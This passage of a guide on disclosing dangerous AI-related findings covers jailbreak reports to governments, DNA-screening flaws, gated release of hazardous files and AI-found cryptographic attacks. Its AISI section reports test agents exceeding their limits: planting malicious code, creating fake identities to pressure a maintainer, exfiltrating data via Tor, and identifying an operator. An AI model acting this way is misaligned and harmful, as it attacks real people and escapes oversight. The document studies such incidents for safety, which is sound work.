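Both accounts may be partly true, because officials could have spent the morning talking to other Anthropic executives. Neither side disputes that Anthropic left the model online after officials asked it to stop. They disagree about whether the evidence justified the request.

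The White House may also have had other motives. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court, though Sacks denied that this had influenced the decision. If any of these reports is right, Amazon's finding may have given some officials a reason to do what they already wanted to do.

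The letter's legal basis is doubtful too. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers Congress never designed for publicly available AI systems and stood on "very shaky legal ground". Ten days earlier, Trump's order on AI security had disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing of new models. Senator Mark Warner, who thinks export limits on frontier models may sometimes make sense, told CyberScoop that such decisions need a transparent process with clear rules.

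### What the finder gives up

#### Control and feedback

Amazon notified the developer first, but it could not control how the government responded once the finding reached the White House. Nobody outside the company knows whether Jassy expected export controls. Amazon has stayed out of the negotiations since then, and some of its employees joke that it "snitched". A finder who only wants a company to patch one flaw can say so in the report, but officials don't have to limit their response to that.

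Most lone researchers who report a finding to a government are much more likely to be ignored than to get a model taken down. Kuszmar, for example, could not interest the FBI in his jailbreak. The government acted fast in the Fable 5 episode, but that report came from Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, who could speak to the Treasury Secretary within hours. The episode is not evidence of how a government treats reports from people it doesn't know.

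A government may also be unable or unwilling to explain what it did with a report. Anthropic, which had lawyers and was willing to send engineers to Washington, still complained that officials would not give it the details, and a lone researcher has less leverage. Trump's order states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a researcher could not use it to demand an answer from Gold Eagle.

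#### The freedom to publish

Sending a finding to a US agency doesn't normally make it secret. US classification rules cover information that the government owns, produces or controls, which usually excludes a finder's own discovery. But the agency can classify its own tests of the finding. If it offers to share the results, the finder will have to sign a lifelong secrecy agreement to see them, and may then find it hard to show that a later article relies only on the original work. A finder who wants to publish should consider declining the offer.

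Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act can restrict information about their design even if a private citizen worked it out. In 1979 the US government persuaded a court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance who had drawn on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after another publication printed similar information. A researcher who gets a chatbot to produce a credible weapon design could face the same law, even if they have never worked for the government.

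The US government can also impose a secrecy order on a patent application, and anyone who defies one risks prison. In 1978 Carl Nicolai and three other inventors received an order after they tried to patent a voice scrambler for citizens' band radio. Officials lifted it later that year, after the inventors protested publicly. The power applies only to patent applications, so it matters to a finder who hopes to patent a training method or a new attack on a cipher, but not to someone who emails a finding to an agency.

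#### Use of the flaw

Intelligence agencies sometimes keep a software flaw secret so that they can use it. The United States and the UK both have a formal process in which officials weigh a flaw's value for spying against the danger of leaving it unfixed, and an outsider who found the flaw has no vote in the decision.

A government body's bad decision can harm the public. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows for its own operations until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's attack tool and released it. Other attackers then used the tool in the 2017 WannaCry attack. Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, but many organizations had not installed it.

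American spies probably have limited use for a jailbreak of an American chatbot, because they can get special access to models in other ways. They would be more interested in unpatched software flaws that a jailbroken model had found, or in a cheap way to train a model to find more. The NSA has a role in Gold Eagle, and the NCSC is part of GCHQ, so staff at a defensive agency may have colleagues with an interest in leaving such a flaw unpatched.

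The best protection is to tell the vendor, or whoever else can fix the flaw, before or at the same time as the agency. Once the vendor has the report, an agency can't keep the flaw open just by staying quiet. The finder should tell the agency that the vendor has been notified, and when.

### How AISI has handled dangerous material

Anyone who gives AISI a dangerous technique has to trust its computer security as well as its staff. The institute has published more about its own failures, some of them serious, than most recipients have.

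AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

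In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance had prevented it.

The activity began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, and AISI noticed the activity three days later only because one agent sent data out through Tor, an anonymity network, and general security monitoring flagged it. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

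During the incident, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and other agents found them and used the accounts it had left behind. The agents did not break out of their sandbox, the sealed environment that separates tests from AISI's other systems. The incident did not involve an outsider's report, but if AISI had given the first agent a finder's jailbreak to test, that agent could have posted the jailbreak too.

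An earlier experiment raises a related concern about anonymity. In April 2026 AISI reported that, despite its precautions, an agent inside one of its sandboxes had named the institute, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research history. A finder's name therefore shouldn't appear in any file that testers load into a sandbox.

Private testers have had similar trouble, so choosing a company over a government institute would not have avoided the problem. Axios reports in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* that the security firm Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, mistakenly gave some of those models internet access, and the models broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company in the test.

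After the July incident, AISI said it would restrict internet access in its cyber tests, require staff to justify any access they grant, and introduce monitoring that can block a running agent. It also began checking past tests for similar behavior it might have missed, and said it intended to have the independent evaluator METR review the incident. These repairs are sensible but recent, and on 1 October AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

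Before sending AISI a working technique, a finder should ask whether the testers will run it on a machine connected to the internet. The finder may also want to agree with AISI on who decides about publication, since AISI publishes its own attack research. In February 2026 it introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems.

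## Gatekeepers for biological findings and for dangerous files

A finder can describe a jailbreak to AISI or a developer and hold back the working prompt until both sides agree on how to handle it. A dangerous file is harder to share in stages because it works for anyone who has a copy, including someone who steals it from the recipient. There may also be nothing to fix, so the main decision is who, if anyone, should have a copy.

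The best-documented case of a hazardous AI finding reaching the people who could act on it comes from biology, where a team found that AI-designed proteins could get past the checks on DNA orders. (A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to help with biology should go to the developer's bounty program.)

### The choices for a hazardous file

In *Structured Access* (2022), the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane described an option between publishing an AI system and keeping it private. The developer keeps control of the system while letting other people use it, usually through a cloud service. The developer has to restrict what users can do and stop them from removing those restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering the system. It is hard to stop them when the software runs on their own computers, because they can change it.

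A lone finder can rarely run such a service, which would need a secure server, identity checks and someone to watch for misuse. In a simpler version, a specialist who doubts that a tool works can send the finder a few harmless test inputs, and the finder can run them and return the results as evidence without sharing the file. This is only safe if the outputs are harmless too.

Deleting the file is the best choice when it has no defensive use, and the only choice when the law forbids possession. Before deleting it, a finder who can legally keep notes should record the file's hash and a general description of what it did, in case a copy later turns up online. But defenders sometimes need the file itself to test a defense.

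Keeping an encrypted copy offline lets the finder help those defenders later. This is sensible while waiting for a reply but a poor permanent arrangement, since the finder could be burgled, lose the password or die. A custodian, an organization that stores the file and decides who may see it, solves those problems. But the finder has to trust the custodian's judgment and security, and few organizations offer this service.

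The finder can also upload the file to a site where each user has to request access. The finder then decides who gets the file, but has to vet strangers.

In a staged release, the developer publishes a weaker version, watches how people use it, and publishes stronger versions if nothing goes wrong. This makes sense if the weaker version is safer and early misuse would be visible and minor, but with a pathogen design tool, the first visible misuse could be an outbreak.

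A researcher who is unsure what to do with a file should first keep it offline, if that is legal, because a published file can't be withdrawn. The researcher can later give the offline copy to a custodian or release it under access controls.

Withholding material can also make an alarming claim harder for outsiders to check. In 2013, researchers who thought they had discovered a new type of botulinum toxin left its genetic sequence out of their papers because no existing antitoxin seemed to work against it. Other laboratories later found that one did. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues use this case and two others to argue that biology's existing security measures are poorly suited to hazardous information.

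### How a team reported a flaw in DNA screening

Scientists who want to study a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company. The company checks the customer and uses software to compare the order with known toxins and pathogens. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., *Science*, 2025) found that freely available AI tools could rewrite dangerous proteins in ways this software did not reliably detect. The rewritten proteins had different sequences but similar predicted shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does.

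The project began at Microsoft in 2023. Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity and asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether such a thing was possible. They generated thousands of variants of the toxin ricin, working only on computers.

#### Telling the people who could fix it

Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how Horvitz and Wittmann approached the leaders of two DNA providers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. The companies ran the variants through their screening software, which failed to detect them. The pair also shared a short paper with a few trusted contacts, including some in government. A biosecurity official at the White House science office called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, the security term for a flaw defenders don't yet know about.

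The team then had to decide who else to tell. Jacob Beal, a scientist at RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, saw little point in keeping the secret from people already close to the problem. The team reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours counted as close enough. This test is a reasonable way to judge how much a briefing would add to someone's abilities, but it doesn't show whether they can be trusted, and many people who could do an experiment in an afternoon have never thought of trying it.

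#### The patches and how well they worked

Wittmann said on Microsoft Research's podcast that the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. But software that could recognize altered ricin might still miss other altered proteins, so the team expanded the test to 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins under export controls or otherwise of concern and 10 came from viruses.

The team used computer predictions to estimate how realistic each variant was and how closely its shape matched the original toxin's. Making and testing tens of thousands of possible toxins would have been unsafe. The variants that scored well on both measures were the most likely to be dangerous, so they were the most important for the software to catch.

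Before the patches, some tools flagged hardly any of these AI-designed variants, while others did better. After the patches, 97 percent of the variants set off an alert, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, but a determined attacker might need only one variant that gets through and works.

Around July 2024, after months of confidential work, the team explained the flaw and the patches to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members include more than 40 companies and organizations in 10 countries. The team also told members where to get the updated software. A public preprint followed in December 2024, and *Science* published the paper in October 2025.

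Later research on the repair is somewhat reassuring. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the patched tools could still recognize variants split into short fragments. Two of the four tools reliably did so with fragments of only 50 nucleotides (DNA letters), compared with the 200 specified in a 2024 US framework. Upgraded versions of the other two also improved.

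Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tested the redesign method on harmless proteins in a laboratory study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. The results suggest that the AI tools they tested may not be good enough to make a protein that escapes the patched software and still works. Members of the original team took part in both studies and don't consider the problem solved. They expect similarity-based screening to become less effective as design tools improve.

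A lone finder could follow the same order, going first to the companies that can fix the flaw, then to the rest of the industry and finally to the public. Getting the attention Horvitz got would be much harder. He could reach a chief executive and the White House, and he consulted the head of Microsoft's security division about handling the disclosure.

### How IBBIS controls access to the data

Fixing the software took far less time than deciding what to publish. Wittmann said the team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent one and a half to two years working out how to release the information. Some of the experts it consulted wanted full disclosure so that others could build on the work, while some feared it would give attackers a guide. The team removed sensitive details from the version it submitted, but the reviewers for *Science* asked it to restore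 some of them.

The solution was to publish the paper and entrust the most sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that, to the company's knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

A researcher who wants the material applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, described three tiers of increasing risk.

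| What the tier holds | How it could help an attacker |
|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | The attacker would not have to set up the design tools |
| The sequences, with a record of which ones the screening software flagged | The attacker would also know which sequences had escaped detection |
| The project's code | The attacker would have the whole process ready to run |

The authors sorted the material by how much it would give an attacker beyond what was already public. They restricted some of it as a result, but also published more, and the *Science* paper contains a lot of information missing from the preprint.

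Unaffiliated researchers can apply, but Alexanian said applicants need either a recognizable institution or "some good explanation" of why they don't have one, along with a reason for wanting the data. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it turned them down and invites them to reply if they think it made a mistake. It treats outsiders better than OpenAI does in its biology bounty, for which OpenAI gives no selection criteria.

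Microsoft paid for the system by giving IBBIS an endowment meant to cover storage and review permanently. The plan allows material to be released once the risk subsides, and another trusted organization to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Wittmann and colleagues also used IBBIS to restrict access to the supplementary data from their 2026 study.

Approved applicants receive the data, which is the weak point. A researcher who breaks the agreement could copy the sequences and nobody could take them back, so this isn't structured access in Shevlane's sense. IBBIS depends on choosing people carefully and on the legal consequences if it chooses badly.

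The application process is also for people who want to receive data, not deposit it. Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was already talking to others about using a similar process for their own hazardous data, so a lone researcher can reasonably ask IBBIS to act as custodian. But IBBIS would be taking on a permanent cost and a security risk without an endowment to pay for them.

### Where to take a biological finding

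A researcher who finds a way past one company's DNA screening should start with that company's biosecurity staff. James Diggans, who set up the biosecurity program at Twist, said he responded to Microsoft's approach with "gratitude and excitement". A stranger should expect more suspicion, because synthesis companies look for customers who may be trying to evade their checks, and an email about doing so could look like part of an attempt. The researcher should say clearly that they have not placed an order, and should never place one to prove the point. As with other recipients, the first message should leave out the method.

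Screening tools often share weaknesses, so reporting a flaw to one company may not be enough. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain that the most studied flaws tend to come from changes in biological knowledge and problems in public databases, which affect many tools at once. They describe how the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC), which maintains a shared definition of dangerous sequences, works to coordinate the response. For a flaw that affects several tools, the SBRC comes closest to doing what CERT/CC does for software.

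IBBIS also lists vulnerability disclosure as part of its work. Alexanian wants AI developers to be able to warn the people who need to respond before a discovery becomes public, and she invited anyone dealing with this kind of problem to get in touch. IBBIS is probably the best first contact for a lone researcher who doesn't know which companies are affected, because it knows the screening companies and has already handled sensitive data from a similar case.

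SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, is better suited to a finding about what an AI model or design tool can do. Its researchers test such systems and could judge whether an apparent new ability is real. It is more like METR and other evaluators than a reporting service, so the finder should ask whether it considers outside findings and who else would see the one being sent.

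The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which also works on biological threats, can help a finder who discovers that somebody else's open-source tool has become dangerous. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) sets out risk levels for tools, criteria for deciding whether a user is legitimate, and ways to verify who the user is. The maintainer may resist taking the tool down but be willing to restrict its riskiest functions, and both of them can use the framework as a starting point. NTI is proposing rules here, so a finder shouldn't assume that it will store a file.

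#### Replacing the biosafety committee

A university's biosafety committee can give a researcher an independent opinion and tell them to stop. A researcher working alone has to find someone else to do this. RAND's Meselson Center has warned that even many institutions lack a systematic way to decide whether to disclose hazardous biological information.

The center has drafted a framework, with a two-part tiered assessment, to help scientists, funders and research managers make that decision. A lone finder could work through the assessment, then ask a biosecurity specialist to challenge the conclusions without seeing the method. The written answers may also be sensitive, so the finder should protect them as carefully as the log. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), a proposed approach to reporting biological tests of AI models, warns that even a report on safety tests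 may draw attention to possible misuse.

An adviser can't forbid publication, but a finder can give an adviser a veto by promising in advance not to publish without their agreement. The promise constrains the finder only if the finder chooses someone willing to say no and stops asking after a refusal.

Specialists may also disagree with one another. At a National Academies workshop, Diggans called for more formal norms on what counts as a significant information hazard. Until such norms exist, a finder who gets conflicting advice about publishing should follow the more cautious adviser.

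### A student's copy of GPT-2

A person who has trained a dangerous language model has no obvious equivalent of IBBIS to turn to. The best-known early example is Connor Leahy, a student in Munich. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. In June, Leahy announced that he had trained a copy of the full-sized model and planned to release it on 1 July.

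The delay gave people time to object. Leahy spoke to OpenAI staff and to Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He then announced in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, that he would not release the model. He had accepted that somebody would eventually build an especially dangerous system, though he didn't think GPT-2 was one, and that researchers would need established habits of caution by then. Overriding OpenAI's decision would make those habits harder to establish.

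His copy also turned out to be considerably weaker than OpenAI's original. He had considered the ethics of releasing a powerful model before finding out how powerful his was. Where testing is safe, a finder should test the model first, because a weak copy may not need a custodian or a difficult decision.

Leahy withheld his replication of GPT-2, but two researchers from Brown University released their own full-sized one in August 2019. OpenAI published progressively larger versions of the model during the year and released the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

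Leahy couldn't have known in June that the model would prove fairly harmless, so this doesn't make his decision pointless. He lost little by waiting, and he could still have released the model later. The example is less helpful for someone with a much more dangerous file. OpenAI could learn from the misuse of a text generator and adjust its plans, but someone who releases working attack code may not get that chance.

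### Gated repositories

Today someone in Leahy's position could upload the model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and require people to request access. Users have to log in and agree to share their username and email address with the owner, who can also ask about things like their employer and intended use.

The approval setting matters most. With automatic approval, anyone who accepts the conditions gets the files immediately, so the owner learns users' names but excludes almost nobody. With manual approval, the owner accepts or rejects each person. The owner can later withdraw someone's access, but this only prevents further downloads. Zenodo, a research archive run by CERN, also lets depositors restrict files and consider individual access requests.

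With manual approval, the finder has to do the expert committee's job. A university email address shows only that someone can use that account, and a convincing research plan is easy to write with a chatbot. NTI's criteria could help the finder ask better questions, but one person working at home can't investigate hundreds of applicants.

A gated repository also has a public page. If its title or description explains what the files do, anyone who reads it learns that such files exist, which creates an attention hazard even if nobody gets access to them. A private repository avoids that problem, but the files are still stored on the site's servers.

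A file can leak even when its owner limits access to approved researchers. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers it had approved. About a week later, someone posted them on the message board 4chan, and copies spread across the internet. Meta could not get the weights back, even though it had far more lawyers and staff than a lone researcher has.

Each approved user adds to the risk of a leak, as does each extra recipient of a report. If each of 50 approved users has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak is about 40 percent. Gated access may be acceptable for a dataset of old jailbreaks that many developers need to train their filters. For a tool that would substantially help someone make a pathogen, even a small chance of a leak is too high, and the finder should keep it offline or find a custodian.

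If someone else has already uploaded the dangerous file, the finder should contact the hosting site privately. A public comment explaining why the file is dangerous could lead many people to download it before the site takes it down.

### Whether withholding a file works

Keeping a file private protects people only if outsiders can't easily make their own. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by researchers at AISI and SecureBio, tested whether four coding agents could rebuild three biological AI tools from published descriptions. Claude Fable 5 refused the task, so the researchers used Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T.

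The simplest of the three tools was a commercial program that designs molecules. The researchers did not name it, and its makers had published a paper but not the code. ProteinMPNN (2022) suggests protein sequences that should fold into a given shape. RFdiffusion3 (2025), the most complex, generates protein structures.

Each agent worked for up to 12 hours in a sealed environment with training data and one graphics processor but no internet access. Each agent made three attempts at each tool with only the abstract of the paper describing it and three with the full text, for a total of 72.

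A separate system then tested the rebuilt tools on data or requests the agents had not seen. It scored each tool on one measure from the original publication, where 100 percent means the rebuilt tool did as well as the original. The table gives the average scores.

| Agent | Molecule tool: abstract / full paper | ProteinMPNN: abstract / full paper | RFdiffusion3: abstract / full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
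| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6 / 100.7 | 101.0 / 109.5 | 19.6 / 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8 / 99.5 | 82.1 / 90.5 | 101.1 / 99.6 (invalid) |
| Kimi K3 | 100.7 / 99.2 | 87.1 / 92.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5 / 99.9 | 67.9 / 76.7 | 2.1 / 18.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on RFdiffusion3 are invalid because it mostly returned near-copies of known protein structures instead of building a generator. Opus 5 reached about 60 percent in its best attempt, but its structures almost entirely lacked a feature that appeared in 98 of 100 structures from the real tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues counted none of the attempts as a clear success.

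RFdiffusion3's own published training code also scored zero when the researchers ran it under the same limits, so looser limits might have changed the agents' result. The agents' failure is therefore weak evidence that a complex tool is safe from someone with more time or better hardware.

The results for ProteinMPNN are more worrying, because the agents did nearly as well with only the abstract as with the full paper. Across all four, the full text raised the average score from 84.5 to 92.2 percent. However, the code for ProteinMPNN was already public, and the agents may have learned it during training. An AI judge found clear or suggestive signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts. Agents would not have that advantage with a new tool known only to its finder.

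The commercial molecule tool is more like a finder's secret file because its code had never been public. All four agents matched its score from the abstract alone. But the score measured only whether the molecules were chemically valid, which all the agents achieved easily. The commercial tool also predicts whether a chemist could make a molecule, and the researchers did not test the copies' ability to predict this. The result shows that an agent can cheaply rebuild part of a closed tool, though perhaps only the easiest part.

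"Cheaply" is accurate, since an average attempt cost about $13 for the molecule tool, $19 for ProteinMPNN and $31 for RFdiffusion3, including the agent and the hardware. By comparison, dozens of academics worked on OpenFold, an earlier project to rebuild the protein-folding system AlphaFold2. Someone trying to copy a dangerous tool could pay for many attempts and keep the best one.

The experiment gave every agent the training data, which an outsider might not be able to get. A finder should therefore guard an unusual dataset at least as closely as the code. Muthupandiyan and colleagues similarly recommend more research on reducing misuse by controlling data.

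A finder might also consider releasing a weaker version, trained without the most dangerous data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by removing viral proteins from the training data of a family of protein models. The models were noticeably worse at predictions about viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans, but almost as good with other proteins.

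Further training on proteins from the removed virus families restored the performance lost to filtering, for about $80 in computing time even for the largest models. Filtering may stop a casual user of the released model, but if the finder also publishes the removed data, even separately, a capable attacker can use it to undo the filtering.

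## Findings that no single company can fix

No vendor can patch a mathematical result or a training idea. A finder can keep a file or a dataset offline, but a result or an idea may fit in a paragraph that any reader can pass on.

Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, another AI governance researcher, suggested in 2020 that researchers ask whether publishing a result would help attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little if they would have worked out the result anyway or can't put it to use. Defenders gain only if they can find a countermeasure and get it to the people at risk. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply copying the disclosure norms of software security, since many harmful uses of AI can't be patched.

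### An attack on a cipher

Cryptographers expect people to attack their designs, and they trust the designs that survive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses new standards through public contests in which anyone may try to break the candidates. It is therefore normal to publish an attack on a candidate, but publishing one on a cipher already in use could expose everyone who relies on it.

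#### HAWK

HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a new standard. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when an Anthropic researcher had Claude Mythos Preview work on it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding, developing and checking an attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the kind of mathematics HAWK uses, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

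The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key size. Cryptographers had expected breaking the smallest version to take about 2^64 steps, but the attack needs about 2^38, or 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. The designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but that would have removed much of the scheme's appeal.

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It published the attack on 28 July and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Publication clearly helped defenders more than attackers, because nobody had deployed HAWK and NIST could still drop it.

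The case also shows how an unknown person could get a cryptographer to take a result seriously. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that a complete attack is very easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. The finder may not need to hand over the code, since the cryptographer can create a test key and choose a message, and the finder can send back a forged signature.

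A theoretical speedup is much harder to demonstrate. Anthropic's second result was a faster attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, weakened from the usual ten rounds of scrambling to seven. Claude found the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A machine-checked proof can help, though an expert still has to confirm that the theorem matches the finder's claim. Someone with a result like this should look for a smaller version of the cipher on which the attack can be run before asking a stranger to read the whole argument.

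#### The RSA records

RSA, another widely used encryption scheme, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X followed by the words "divides RSA-260", a claim anyone could confirm with one division.

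Lu said almost nothing about his method except, probably as a joke, that he had used "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he had seemingly used no AI. kjfriedo's headline, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits graphics processors and AI agents.

Stephen Weis broke Lu's record 16 days later. His announcement, Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the number, its two factors and one sentence saying that he factored it with Claude. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, describes him as an Anthropic researcher who used idle graphics processors. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, he had Claude adapt existing factoring software to run on them, and the job took ten days and about 30 processor-years. That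 equals about 1,100 processors running at once.

Neither record threatens ordinary RSA keys, which usually have at least 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?*, an anonymous website that tracks such attacks, estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. It attributes the records to faster engineering rather than a mathematical breakthrough.

Lu and Weis could safely publish their answers because the challenge numbers protect nothing and the factors don't reveal how anyone found them. Someone who factored a 2,048-bit challenge number should show the proof privately before announcing it. Publishing the factors still wouldn't reveal the method, but every capable attacker would learn that one exists, which is the idea hazard Bostrom described.

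#### The warning of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

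The government had kept the matter quiet for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that by late November people were speculating online that encryption had been broken, though no public evidence confirmed a practical break.

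On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and Google and Mozilla sped up their own transitions. The warning gave defenders something useful to do without giving attackers the method. Rivals could also infer from it that there was something to find, but the rumors had already suggested that.

The NSA went further than controlling publication. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them had complied, and the joint statement does not mention a pause. According to the Reuters sources, the NSA is considering further restrictions, including security clearances for sensitive work and a first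 look at significant findings. It may also seek to limit commercial users' ability to look for weaknesses with AI. Reuters could not establish how widely the rules would apply, so it is unclear whether they would cover a person working at home.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks slowing the research is a mistake. She sees this as different from holding back a result, and she supports careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to assess a discovery and protect deployed systems (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that cryptography became strong through open scrutiny, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial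 interest in the field.

The case for a pause depends on how a rival is most likely to learn of a weakness. US intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, and pausing the research leaves less to steal. But if rivals can make the same discoveries themselves, defenders lose their head start during a pause. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models could too. That supports Goldwasser's argument, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees it.

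#### Who can receive a cryptographic result

If nobody uses a scheme yet, its designers are the best people to tell first. They can check the attack quickly and withdraw the scheme, as HAWK's designers did.

The designers of a widely used cipher can't remove it from the computers that use it. NIST can revise its standards, but posting a finding to its public mailing list publishes it. It is safer to write privately to a NIST staff member, leaving out the method, and ask how to proceed.

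An academic cryptographer can check whether the result is real before it alarms anyone. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which launched in November 2026, lists 21 academic cryptographers, including Dan Boneh at Stanford and Phong Nguyen at Inria in Paris. The group advises on how to disclose a break and communicate with those affected, which is the help a lone researcher needs. Anthropic published findings on another kind of cryptography on 30 November, and the group had assessed them by 1 December.

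But that assessment concerned a public result, and the group's website doesn't promise to keep a private one confidential. Its contact address is for people who want to contribute. A first email should therefore say only that the sender may have a serious result on a deployed scheme, and ask which member could discuss it securely. Members work in several countries and serve in a personal capacity, which may suit someone wary of the secrecy that can follow a report to an intelligence agency.

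If an expert confirms the attack, NIST and the companies that make browsers, operating systems and other widely used software need to hear next. They will need far longer than the 45 days CERT/CC usually allows before disclosure. Even with large engineering teams, Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027, a schedule they consider aggressive. Attackers can also store encrypted messages now and read them later, so a new cipher can't protect what they have already copied. This is a reason to tell people early that they need to switch, even if the attack method stays secret for years.

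None of this is settled procedure. In July, Anthropic asked how researchers should react if a model broke cryptography that is in real use, and said academia, government and industry would all have to help answer the question.

### A better way to train models

Shevlane and Dafoe's test gives a strong reason not to publish an inexpensive training method that makes models much more capable. The companies best able to use the method could adopt it within weeks, which would leave less time to prepare for more dangerous models.

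#### Private by default

Two organizations that worried about such discoveries decided to keep their research private by default. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in 2018 that most of its new results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. It also wanted its researchers to be free to think without first asking whether each idea was safe to publish.

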